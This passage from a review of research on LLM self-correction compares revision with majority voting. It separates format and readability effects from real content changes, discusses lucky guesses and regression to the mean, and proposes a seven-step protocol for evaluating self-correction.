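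The programs corrected more answers than they corrupted at every threshold. With six of eight required, they corrected about 12% of the wrong votes and corrupted no right ones. Running a program adds outside information, so this was not intrinsic self-correction. In an earlier test with gpt-oss-20b, executing the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, while asking the model to predict their outputs changed no votes at the same threshold. The 3.3-point gain came from only five distinct questions.

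Ma and Zhang did not equalise compute, since they used the programs in addition to the 16 attempts. A vote over about 24 attempts would be a fairer baseline, but it would probably have gained little, because the extra attempts seldom agreed on a new answer.

They also tried help from a stronger model, Qwen3-30B. With five of eight required, its answers raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 69.6% to 83.6%. But a vote over those eight answers alone scored 84.0%, so the weaker model's 16 attempts added nothing.

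### Experiments that favour revision

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the main contrary result. It tested five open-weight models of at least 20 billion parameters on two years of AIME and on GPQA. Each model made three, six or nine attempts, either independently or one after another with the earlier attempts visible. Sequential revision was more accurate in 43 of 45 comparisons. With six attempts on AIME 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with sequential revision and 30.0% with independent attempts.

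Both methods were limited to 4,096 tokens per attempt, but they did not necessarily use the same number of tokens. A problem that needs 10,000 tokens would hit this limit on every independent attempt, whereas a sequential chain can continue from where it stopped. Part of the gain may therefore come from finishing the first solution. Some scores also conflict. For GPT-OSS-120B with six attempts on AIME 2024, sequential revision scores 66.7% in the main results but at most 56.7% in a later comparison of voting rules, the same as parallel sampling.

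Revision and voting can also be combined. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) describes a method that runs many reasoning traces in parallel and prompts the model to correct a trace when its confidence drops. On AIME 2025 with Qwen3-8B, the method scored 83.3%, compared with 70.0% for ordinary voting that used a similar number of tokens. The difference is four problems out of 30.

In *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision*, Xi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to criticise solutions by Llama3-8B. With a vote over five answers, adding a critique and rewrite to each raised accuracy on MATH from 15.6% to 30.7%. Voting without the critic was less accurate even with two or three times as many samples. Returning the last of several revisions was less accurate than voting over them. However, GPT-4o wrote the critic's training examples,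 so this is help from another model, not self-correction.

### Tokens are not the only cost

In the main comparison, Mirzaei counted only the tokens a model wrote, but revision also makes the model read its earlier work. To choose among eight solutions, a model read 1.25 to 1.42 tokens for every token it wrote, compared with 0.22 to 0.37 for plain sampling. Counting both kinds of token widened the 3B model's deficit on MATH-500 from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

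Revision also leaves a model less space for new reasoning, because it has to read its earlier draft. If a fixed window of W tokens holds everything the model reads and writes, a question of length q and a draft of length m leave about W − q − m tokens. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) tested this trade-off in models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings where both had the same window and number of attempts. Voting's lead was largest in small windows and nearly vanished in large ones, so the space taken up by reading matters less when the window is large.

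Either approach can cost less. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) lists GPT-5's input at an eighth of the output price, and input the provider has already stored at an eightieth. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, sequential runs cost 29 times as much as parallel ones on a search benchmark ($5,588 against $193), but less than a sixth as much on a software benchmark ($2,024 against $12,719). Sequential runs also take longer, because each revision must wait for the previous one, while independent attempts can run at the same time.

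Yang and colleagues counted the cost of every call in dollars. The table shows their results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 mathematics problems, with Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, for comparison.

| | Right answers | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, one answer, critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, vote over three answers | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, model picks one of three answers | 52 | $0.176 |
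| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

Revision and voting gained about the same number of right answers per dollar, though one of revision's two gains came from filling in a blank answer. The other model tested with revision, Qwen3-Next-80B, fell from 31 right answers to 30. A single answer from Claude Opus 5.5 beat every Flash option and cost less than Flash's vote, though the vote would cost $0.072 at DeepSeek's half-price, off-peak rate.

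These models are newer and stronger than Qwen2.5, but still much weaker than the leading models. Neither Mirzaei nor Ma and Zhang tested a leading model, so revision might still beat voting for the best models. Testing this would require problems that those models still get wrong.

### When a vote returns the wrong answer

The accuracy of a vote depends on how often the wrong answers agree. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and makes seven attempts. If its wrong attempts all give different answers, the vote is right at least 84% of the time. If they all give the same answer, the vote is right only 29% of the time, and more attempts lower its accuracy further.

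Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five tests with thinking on and off, making eight attempts at each problem. For both models on all five tests, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. But thinking also cut the average share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%, so there were fewer problems on which voting could fail.

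Giving more weight to confident answers did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test that Althoubi tried. The weighted vote picked a different answer from the plain vote only 1.5% of the time.

On very hard problems, the right answer may not appear in any sample. At a solve rate of 1%, a model needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and at 0.1% it needs 693. Even then, a vote would almost certainly discard the one correct answer. As Rance and colleagues point out, each further problem solved by sampling alone often takes exponentially more computation, so progress on these problems requires better individual answers. Revision could produce them, although it tends to explore fewer approaches than fresh attempts.

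### Work that cannot be put to a vote

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare. Two correct proofs or long programs seldom match word for word, so the olympiad systems in the previous section had to rely on a verifier.

For code, tests can replace the vote. Yang and colleagues chose whichever of three programs passed the most examples supplied with the problem. This gave 453 correct programs out of 500, compared with 437 when the model made the choice, with its first program used if it failed to name one. Choosing between two attempts by testing them raised the number of problems Qwen3-Next-80B solved from 76 to 82 out of 100, while a critique and revision left it at 76.

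With a reliable checker, revising first and restarting later can be the best use of a compute budget. *WybeCoder* (2026) studies systems that write programs and machine-checked proofs that the programs work. With GPT-5, a single agent made better use of extra calls than two independent copies up to about 22 calls, and the two copies did better after that. For a system of several agents that split the task into parts, the switch came at about 1,200 calls.

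Some tasks don't allow a fresh attempt, because the model's actions change something outside it. On 160 tasks in simulated apps, Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its own progress after every two steps. It completed 55 tasks, compared with 78 when it made a single attempt at each without the reviews.

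## Gains that come from answers becoming readable

Experimenters usually have a program grade the answers, since there are too many to read. They instruct the model to end its response in a set form, such as "Final answer: 42". The program searches the text for that form and compares what it finds with the answer key. If it finds nothing, it usually marks the answer wrong.

The grading program may fail to find a readable answer because the model used an unexpected format or reached its token limit before answering. Revision is a second chance to produce one, so the program may record a correction even though the model did not change its conclusion. If the first answer was correct but the revision runs out of tokens before giving an answer, the program records a corruption.

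### How much the reading rule matters

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules for extracting answers from five reasoning models' output. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% with a strict rule and 89.6% with a more permissive one.

They also asked each model for its answer again by giving it the question and its own earlier output, switching thinking off, and having it continue from the word "Answer:". On MMLU, this raised the five models' scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points over the best extraction rule for each. A second call with no instruction to check the answer can therefore produce a gain as large as many of those reported for self-correction.

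Larger models can also put their answers in the wrong form. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) asked 36 models to end with "Final answer:" followed by their answer. Llama-3 70B used the wrong form on over 60% of mathematics problems. Grading programs can also misjudge an answer they have found, for example by treating "2.00" and "2$" as different. On MATH, the standard program agreed with a more careful grader on only 73.3% of answers.

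Token limits can lower scores even more. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% on GSM8K instead of about 92% because the limit cut off its thinking before it reached an answer.

Models leave more answers unfinished on harder problems. Althoubi found that models hit a 32,768-token limit on fewer than 1% of attempts at MATH-500, while the four reasoning models hit it on 6.8% to 11.4% of attempts at AIME. Revision could therefore seem to help most on hard problems simply because more of the first answers were unfinished.

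### Splitting the gain

In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang separate these effects with an exact formula:

total change = content effect + recovered answers − lost answers

The content effect is the number of corrections minus the number of corruptions among problems with a readable answer both before and after revision. Recovered answers were unreadable at first and correct after revision. Lost answers were correct at first and unreadable after revision. The formula divides each number by the total number of problems, and the terms for recovered and lost answers together make up the format effect.

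Suppose a model revises its answers to 100 problems.

| Answer readable | Problems | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | 78 | 59 | 58 |
| Only after | 18 | 0 | 12 |
| Only before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 70 |

Accuracy rises by 10 points, but the content effect is −1 point. The other 11 points come from 12 recovered answers minus one lost answer. If the 78 problems in the first row include two corrections and three corruptions, the usual count adds the 12 recovered answers to the two corrections and reports that 14 of 40 wrong answers were corrected, a rate of 35%. Among answers that were readable both times, two of 19 wrong answers were corrected, a rate of 11%.

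Leaving unreadable answers out of each score can still make the comparison misleading. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses that convention, which is harmless there because 99.9% of the answers were readable. In the example, it would turn the 10-point gain into a two-point loss, from 75% (60 out of 80) to 73% (70 out of 96), because the two scores would cover different sets of problems.

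### Better prompts reversed the effect

Chen, Qu and Wang tested Gemma-4-12B and four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8, 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. The tasks covered mathematics, multiple-choice questions, trivia and programming. Each model answered a question and then reviewed its answer up to twice, without being told whether it was right. The study included 25 pairs of model and task, plus four repeats with a reworded review prompt, for a total of 29 combinations.

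In the 12 combinations where at least 5% of the first answers were unreadable, the format effect was larger than the content effect by a median of 5.5 points.

The first version of the experiment had faulty prompts. They showed the answer format with a placeholder, which models sometimes copied instead of filling in. The review prompt also encouraged models to redo the whole problem, and they often ran out of tokens. The researchers then replaced the placeholder with a real example, asked for a brief review and raised the token limits.

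They ran eight combinations both ways, and the apparent effect of revision changed sign in four. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| | Old prompts: total | Old prompts: format | New prompts: total | New prompts: format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, GSM8K | −9.0 | −10.3 | +1.0 | 0.0 |
| 2B, MMLU | −5.3 | −5.7 | +8.0 | +10.3 |
| 4B, GSM8K | −6.8 | −6.5 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| 0.8B, ARC | +0.7 | −3.7 | −4.0 | +0.7 |

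Format explains the first three reversals almost entirely. It doesn't explain the last one, on ARC (multiple-choice science questions), where the format effect was in the opposite direction to the total effect. The old ARC results are also unreliable, because the program sometimes took a stray letter from unfinished reasoning as the answer.

A further test varied only the review prompt. The format effect was +10.5 points when the 4B model briefly reviewed its MMLU answers and −1.0 points when it had to derive the result again step by step. The content effect was zero both times.

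### Forcing a readable answer

When a revision makes an answer readable, the answer itself may also have changed, so the formula alone can't show that the model had the same answer all along. To test this, the researchers kept the text of each first and revised response, added a phrase such as "Final answer (a single letter):" and let the model write only a valid option. For GSM8K, they allowed only digits and a few number symbols. This made every answer readable in all 14 combinations they tried.

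If format caused the apparent gains, the total effect should then shrink towards the content effect. The table shows the effects, in points, for the six combinations in which at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable.

| | First answers unreadable | Total effect | Content effect | Total with forced answers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, MMLU | 14.3% | +2.0 | −2.3 | −1.7 | 85% |
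| 2B, MMLU | 22.7% | +8.0 | −2.3 | −0.3 | 81% |
| 4B, TruthfulQA | 10.5% | +3.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 75% |
| 9B, MMLU | 19.8% | +14.5 | +0.8 | +5.3 | 67% |
| 4B, CommonsenseQA | 15.0% | +7.0 | 0.0 | +2.5 | 64% |
| 4B, MMLU | 18.8% | +10.5 | 0.0 | +4.8 | 55% |

The median is 71%. (The paper says this figure covers eight combinations, but only these six meet its 8% threshold.)

Gains of about five points remained for the 4B and 9B models on MMLU. Chen, Qu and Wang suggest that the content effect may miss some real changes among the unreadable answers, or that forcing an answer may prompt the model to do a little more work. Unfinished reasoning could also explain some of the remainder. A model forced to answer halfway through a problem has to guess, whereas a revision lets it finish. In that case, the extra computation helps by completing the reasoning rather than by correcting a mistake.

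Another test suggests that revision can be a poor way to recover an answer. When the old prompts had left an answer unreadable, the researchers added "Therefore, my final answer is" and let the model write up to 32 more tokens. On GSM8K, the 4B model gave the right answer in 63.5% of these cases, compared with 19.2% after full revision. But on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, full revision recovered clearly more right answers than the shortcut.

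### Results by model size

The smallest models, 0.8B and 2B, did change some answers, between 4.5% and 19.9% of those that were readable both times. These changes usually lowered accuracy, with a content effect of −2.3 to −5.3 points in five of the models' six combinations and +1.0 in the other.

Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters rarely changed a readable answer. Excluding programming and ARC, they changed at most 3.1% of readable answers in 11 of 13 combinations, and the content effect in those 11 was close to zero. Gemma-4-12B gained 4.0 points on MMLU and 3.0 on MATH without changing any readable answers.

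The two exceptions were on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, where the content effect was +3.0 points for the 4B model and +0.7 for the 9B model. The 9B model also gained 2.4 points on HumanEval, all from the content effect, but this gain amounts to only about four programs.

The researchers also tested two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B. Their apparent gains on MMLU and MATH were the biggest in the paper, but the content effect was zero in all five cases.

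| | Total effect (points) | Content effect (points) | Readable before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy3, GSM8K | +8.0 | 0.0 | 72% |
| Hy3, MMLU | +27.5 | 0.0 | 51% |
| Nemotron, GSM8K | +9.0 | 0.0 | 74% |
| Nemotron, MMLU | +17.5 | 0.0 | 64% |
| Nemotron, MATH | +15.5 | 0.0 | 60% |

### Why a content effect of zero can mislead

The content effect covers only problems with readable answers before and after revision, and these are probably easier than the rest. The difference can be large. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), with a 512-token limit on GSM8K, 99.0% of the answers that a model finished were right, compared with 31.8% of those that the limit cut off. If 99% of the readable answers are already right, revision can raise their accuracy by at most one percentage point. A content effect of zero may therefore mean that there were almost no errors to correct.

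The large-model test was also small. The host withdrew Hy3 partway through, which left 153 MMLU questions, about 78 of them with readable answers both times. Hy3 changed none of these 78 answers, but a model that changed nearly 4% of its answers would still have a 5% chance of changing none of them. Four of the five cases had too many unreadable first answers to meet the paper's threshold for inclusion in the main results.

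The Qwen3.5 and Gemma models ran with thinking mode off, so their results may not carry over to reasoning models that write long traces. The new review prompt also included an instruction not to repeat the full derivation, which may have discouraged real corrections. But when the 4B model had to derive its answers again, the content effect was still −0.5 points on GSM8K and zero on MMLU.

Other experiments that control the answer's form give mixed results. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* required a strict machine-readable format, and revision changed five models' accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics by only −1.4 to +0.5 points. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) converted all answers to one format before scoring, and a first round of revision still raised accuracy on tasks about running code backwards, so readability can't explain every gain.

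### Which earlier results are in doubt

The most doubtful gain is Zhang's for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. Its starting score of 17.4% is far too low, since the older Llama3-8B scored 71.0% in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Zhang's score for Qwen2.5-7B was 21.7%, while Mirzaei measured 88.7% on a sample of the same test.

Zhang's results also depend on how the program reads answers. After revision, Qwen2.5-32B scored 37.1% when the program followed the model's decision to keep or change its answer, and 0.0% when the program looked for an answer in the second response itself.

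Counting unreadable answers would not catch every such problem. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens on 650 of 1,319 first attempts and on 546 revisions. Zhang had it give a short answer in those cases, so only two first answers and four revised ones were unreadable. Some of its corrections and corruptions may be different guesses from unfinished reasoning, but the formula would count them as content.

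The "Wait" cue raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points, but the first attempts were limited to 750 tokens, so this gain needs the same check. CorrectBench's large gain on GPQA also needs it.

Gains from training can also come partly from answer format. In *Same Answer, New Box* (2026), format accounted for 82% of the apparent gains from reinforcement learning on new kinds of task, but for almost none of the gain in one 32B model. Some of S2R's large rise in accuracy may also come from format, since S2R started from a model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

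A high starting score limits how much of a gain can come from unreadable answers becoming readable, because an answer must be readable to be marked right. Gemini 3 Pro Preview started at 97.0% on the satisfiability problems used by Stav and colleagues, so at most 3% of its first answers were unreadable. Mistral Large started at 34.6%, so up to 65.4% of its first answers could have been unreadable.

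A model that scores well at first can still revise a right answer into an unreadable one, which could explain part of the drop in GPT-4's GSM8K score in a 2023 paper. Unreadable revisions can't explain all the harm in that paper, because its examples include GPT-3.5 replacing a readable right answer with a readable wrong one.

Recovered answers also can't explain the gains that Kang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues measured within reasoning traces, because both comparisons began with an answer the model had already stated. Mathematicians graded the contest proofs, so those scores didn't depend on a program finding a final answer.

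## Measuring the gain without rewarding lucky answers

A correct answer can be a guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions on a four-option test and guesses at random on the rest. It gets 50% right from knowledge and a quarter of the other 50% by luck, for a score of 62.5%. On a second look, it keeps the answers it knows and guesses again on the others. The table shows the share of all questions with each outcome.

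| | Right after the second look | Wrong after the second look |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 53.1% | 9.4% |
| Wrong at first | 9.4% | 28.1% |

The second look corrects 9.4% of the questions and corrupts 9.4%, so the score stays at 62.5%. But the correction rate c is 25%, and a paper that gave only this figure would seem to describe a model that can fix a quarter of its mistakes. (The corruption rate γ is 15%, which puts the model exactly at its break-even point.)

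Counting a question as solved if any answer is right makes guessing look even better. The score rises from 62.5% to 71.9% after two guesses and to 97.2% after ten. This score measures coverage, and a model that has to return one answer can't reach it by guessing.

Models don't choose evenly among the possible answers when they guess. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gave two models the possible answers to logic problems without the clues. Random guessing would have been right about 30% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B was right 17% of the time and Grok 4.3 only 4% or 12%, depending on the prompt, because they often declined to answer or stuck to an earlier answer. Models may also keep their first guess when asked to revise. On one multiple-choice test in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025), revision changed very few answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Experimenters therefore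 have to measure how much luck contributes rather than calculate it from the number of options.

### Problems called hard because the first attempt failed

Luck can also create a false link between difficulty and the benefit of revision. In the example above, suppose an experimenter calls a question hard if the model's first answer was wrong and easy if it was right. After the second look, accuracy rises from 0% to 25% on the hard questions and falls from 100% to 85% on the easy ones. Revision seems to help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones, even though the model only guessed again.

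Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme first result partly reflects good or bad luck, which the second result is unlikely to repeat.

Sorting the questions by a separate attempt, used for nothing else, removes the false pattern. The model fails only questions it guesses at, so its accuracy on the questions it fails in this attempt is 25% both before and after revision. On the questions it passes, its accuracy is 85% both times.

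Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, found a similar pattern when comparing two versions of a model. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 each answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times, and Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher overall. Among the questions that Llama 3 got right no more than twice, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those it got right at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved. Cacioli left out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong, which made the pattern sharper because a question that Llama 3 always missed stayed in only if Llama 3.1 got it right at least once.

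Some self-correction experiments measure recovery only among first answers that failed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) uses this method to test whether models correct overconfident claims about causes when prompted to reconsider. The paper states that it lacks a control in which the model gets the same instruction in a new conversation, without its first answer.

### What a fresh attempt would have achieved

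When a model revises every answer, luck alone produces no net gain on average. This no longer holds if the experiment retries only the failures, reports only the corrections or gives the model several chances to succeed. The experimenter then needs to know how many of the same problems fresh attempts would have solved.

Verma (2026) made this comparison for program repair in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote programs for 378 short tasks and had up to eight retries whenever a program failed its tests. In one condition, the model received only the original task again. In the other three, it also saw its failed program, along with only a notice that it had failed, the details of a failed test, or those details and an instruction to work out what went wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

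| | First program | Fresh attempts | Notice of failure | Test details | Test details and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Test details seem to help the smallest model by 12.2 points when compared with its first program, but it scored 6.1 points lower with them than with fresh attempts. The bare notice did just as well as the test details for that model, and the two never differed reliably for the other models. Verma attributes the shortfall to seeing the failed program. When the models could see it, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts.

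Verma also found that seeing the failed program did less harm to models with better first attempts, with a correlation of 0.96 across six model configurations. This is partly because a better model has fewer failures to retry. The loss was between 11% and 18% of the failed first programs in five configurations and about 7% in the most accurate one.

A model that fails a problem repeatedly may still be able to solve it. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, collected 290 cases in which a small code model had failed a task's public tests on all eight earlier attempts. Each case then got four new attempts under each of several conditions. A case counted as solved only if a new program passed both the public tests and a set of tests that never appeared in the prompt.

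| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed program | 8 |
| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |

Test feedback solved 26 problems on which eight attempts had failed, but fresh attempts also solved 26. A paper that reported only the last row would leave out that comparison. The feedback contained useful information, since it beat generic advice given with the same program, but it only made up for the harm of showing the program. İşcan cautions that the tie doesn't prove the two methods are equally good.

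Both experiments used models with at most 7 billion parameters and told them when a program had failed, so the results don't show how a large reasoning model would do when checking its own work. The control would work just as well for such a model. For example, it could test whether revising answers on Humanity's Last Exam, where many of them changed, was any better than answering again.

Fresh attempts also have to match the revisions in number and compute. In *Refining Over Resampling*, a vote over eight revised solutions beat a vote over eight unrevised ones in 18 of 20 comparisons. But each revised solution took 12 extra model calls, so a control with the same total number of calls would have had 104 fresh attempts.

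### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Fresh attempts show how often another try succeeds, but we have to read the reasoning to tell whether a particular right answer was lucky.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning as well as the final answers for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question in numbered steps, and physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution. Of the 237 solutions, 154 had the right answer, but 24 of those contained an error.

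Most of the 24 errors did not undermine the answer. Eight were in approaches the model abandoned or steps it later corrected, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation errors too small to affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer.

One of these two questions asked, among other things, whether a mute on a violin would raise or lower a certain resonance frequency. The model correctly answered that the frequency would fall, but its reason was that the amplitude would decrease, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass. The other question asked how many values in a physical theory lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that two of them were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, so both are below 14 and the count was still right.

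A false step in the reasoning is weak evidence that a correct answer was lucky. A grader who failed every solution with a false step would penalise successful self-correction, because a model that repairs a mistake leaves the mistake in the text.

Other studies give much higher figures. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had ten models answer questions using supplied passages. Human annotators marked a step as unfaithful if it contradicted the passages or made a claim that did not follow from them. Of the solutions with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

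Althoubi estimated luck without reading any reasoning. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share K of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, with a chance g of being right. Its accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)g, which gives

K = (a − g)/(1 − g)

Gemma-3-12B scored 38.6% on the four-option science test GPQA-Diamond, so K, the estimated share of questions it answered without guessing, is (0.386 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 18%. Random guesses on the other 82% would be right a quarter of the time, which is 20.5% of the whole test. By this estimate, 53.0% of the model's right answers were guesses.

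This also limits how well a model could judge its own answers. Althoubi considers the chance that a confidence score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. A perfect score would always do so for an answer the model knew, but for a guess it could do no better than a coin toss. The highest possible value, which Althoubi calls the guessing ceiling, is therefore

K/a + ½(1 − K)g/a

The ceiling is 0.9 in the example that opened this section and 0.735 for Gemma. Agreement among Gemma's eight attempts reached 0.605, which is not as poor as it looks when compared with a maximum of 1.

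The estimate that 53.0% of Gemma's right answers were lucky depends heavily on how often its guesses are right. If Gemma could always rule out one wrong option, a third of its guesses would be right, and about 80% of its right answers would be lucky. If tempting wrong options meant that only 15% of its guesses were right, the lucky share would be about 28%.

The three studies count different things and divide by different totals, as the table shows. The percentages for Yeadon and colleagues come from their published counts.

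| | Starting from | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 right answers | 15.6% contained a false step |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 154 right answers | 1.3% had no valid argument |
| Yeadon and colleagues | 107 solutions with a false step | 22.4% had the right answer |
| Pham and colleagues | Solutions with an unfaithful step | 49.5% had the right answer |
| Althoubi | Gemma's right answers on GPQA-Diamond | An estimated 53.0% were guesses |

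The third and fourth rows are the most similar, but even they use different definitions of an error. In GRACE, a true fact that a model recalls from memory counts as unfaithful if the passages don't support it. Pham and colleagues also chose their 437 test solutions because three language models had disagreed about them, so 49.5% is not an estimate for ordinary solutions. None of these figures gives the share of self-corrections that are lucky.

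The share of lucky answers may also fall as models improve. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave correct answers about 16 percentage points more often than correct reasoning. In its own tests, the gap was smaller for the best and largest models.

### Two hidden worlds behind one prompt

Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, designed a test that can detect an unsupported answer without using an answer key or reading the model's reasoning. Each prompt showed a table of five candidates and the rules for qualifying. The model had to name the only candidate that qualified or answer that no such candidate was established. One entry in the table was missing, and it could decide whether a second candidate also qualified. Bronder told the model that a missing entry was unknown, not false, and let it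 look up the entry with one tool call.

Each prompt had two hidden versions of the problem behind it, and the missing value left a single qualifying candidate in only one of them. A model that named a candidate without looking up the value would be right in that version and wrong in the other, despite seeing the same text in both. To detect such answers, a program tried every possible value for the missing entry and checked whether the right answer changed.

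This design also keeps lucky revisions from counting as gains. If a model withdraws its answer without learning anything new, the change counts as a correction in one world and a corruption in the other, so the two cancel. A net gain can come only from information about which world the model is in.

Qwen3-32B gave unsupported answers in 33 of 512 responses. Bronder continued the conversation from each of these answers with three different tool replies. The model withdrew its answer all 33 times when the reply ruled it out, and kept it all 33 times when the reply supported it. When the reply had the same format and length but gave no value, the model never changed its answer, so an extra turn alone was not enough to prompt a correction.

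In an earlier experiment, Qwen answered 64 such prompts, each scored in one world. It got 54 right, but 11 of those were unsupported and right by luck. The ten wrong answers were also unsupported. When a program detected the 21 unsupported answers and supplied the missing value, the model corrected all ten wrong answers, and the 11 lucky ones stayed right. The number of answers that were both right and supported rose from 43 to 64, but accuracy rose only from 54 to 64, less than half of that improvement.

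The tasks are artificial, and the method works only when a program can list every possible value of the missing information. Gemma 4 looked up the missing entry in all 512 of its responses, so it gave no unsupported answers to correct. The corrections were also not intrinsic self-correction, because the new evidence came from a tool. For studying intrinsic self-correction, the useful part of the design is the reply with no information, which separates the effect of being asked again from the effect of receiving new information.

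### A protocol for testing self-correction

These results suggest a procedure with seven steps.

1. Score each problem before and after revision by the same rule, and record all four outcomes, not just the net change. Recording whether each answer was readable also separates changes of content from the format repairs described in *The Calibration Floor*. This step costs almost nothing, because the experimenter already has the answers.

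2. Give the model a fresh attempt at every problem it revises, with the same settings and any useful instructions from the revision prompt. If revision uses more computation, allow enough fresh attempts to match. This rules out gains that any second try would bring, and roughly doubles the cost of the revision stage. The same control works for harm. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 without help and 100 after receiving material from another model. Only the difference of 72 is due to the added material.

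3. Repeat the whole sequence several times for each problem. In Cacioli's comparison, single attempts missed 179 of the 425 questions on which the model had reliably changed, and 83 of the 329 changes they did show were not reliable. Repetition also exposes random guessing. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a model guessing among five options would be right ten times out of ten only about once in ten million. A model with a steady bias towards the right option would still pass. The cost rises in proportion to the number of repeats.

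4. Before the test, decide when the model stops and which answer counts, without using the answer key. This rules out scores that a deployed system couldn't reach. Verma's models stopped as soon as a program passed the tests used for scoring, which was fair to all the conditions but makes each score a measure of coverage. Choosing the best round afterwards also uses the key. If ten rounds had no real effect and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best would look about 2.3 points better than it was. The price of this step is a lower score, because the system's own mistakes in checking now count.

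5. Use a paired test to compare revision with the fresh attempt. McNemar's exact test ignores problems on which both succeed or both fail, and asks whether the rest split more unevenly than coin tosses would. In İşcan's experiment, 25 cases were solved only by fresh attempts and seven only by retries that showed the failed program. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in favour of fresh attempts about once in 1,000 times. The test is free, but small effects need many problems. If the two methods differ on 10% of problems, it takes about 2,000 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. With repeated runs, the experimenter should average the results for each problem first, because ten runs on one problem are not ten independent problems.

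6. Report corrections and corruptions by difficulty, using separate attempts to sort the problems. This rules out regression to the mean and shows losses on easy problems that an average can hide. *MatSciBench* (2025), which tests materials science, reports both. Across five models, revision improved 233 answers and worsened 342, and accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. The extra attempts cost computation, and each group has fewer problems than the full set. Sorting is also imprecise with few attempts. A problem with a 10% solve rate has a 43% chance of defeating a model eight times in a row.

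7. Have experts grade the reasoning for a sample of answers, including as many of the corrections as possible. In the opening example, only 20% of the right first answers were guesses, but all of the corrections were. Graders should look for a valid argument for the final answer rather than a text without mistakes. This step can catch lucky answers that survive every other control, but it is the most expensive in human time.

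Experts also disagree when they check solutions for errors. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on exactly which step contained it.

Automatic grading is cheaper than expert grading but misses many errors. In *EngTrace* (2025), a test of engineering problems, automatic arithmetic checks and a language model together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

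Graders should not see the answer key while they judge the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors with and without the key. It helped them flag solutions with wrong answers, but there was no sign that it helped with the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error. When seven of the models were told that wrong answers were correct, the share of those solutions they flagged fell by 65.9 percentage points.

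The answer key also needs checking. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer wrong or unphysical for 16 of the 99 questions they examined closely. When the key is wrong, a model that changes a wrong answer to the right one can be scored as having corrupted a correct answer.

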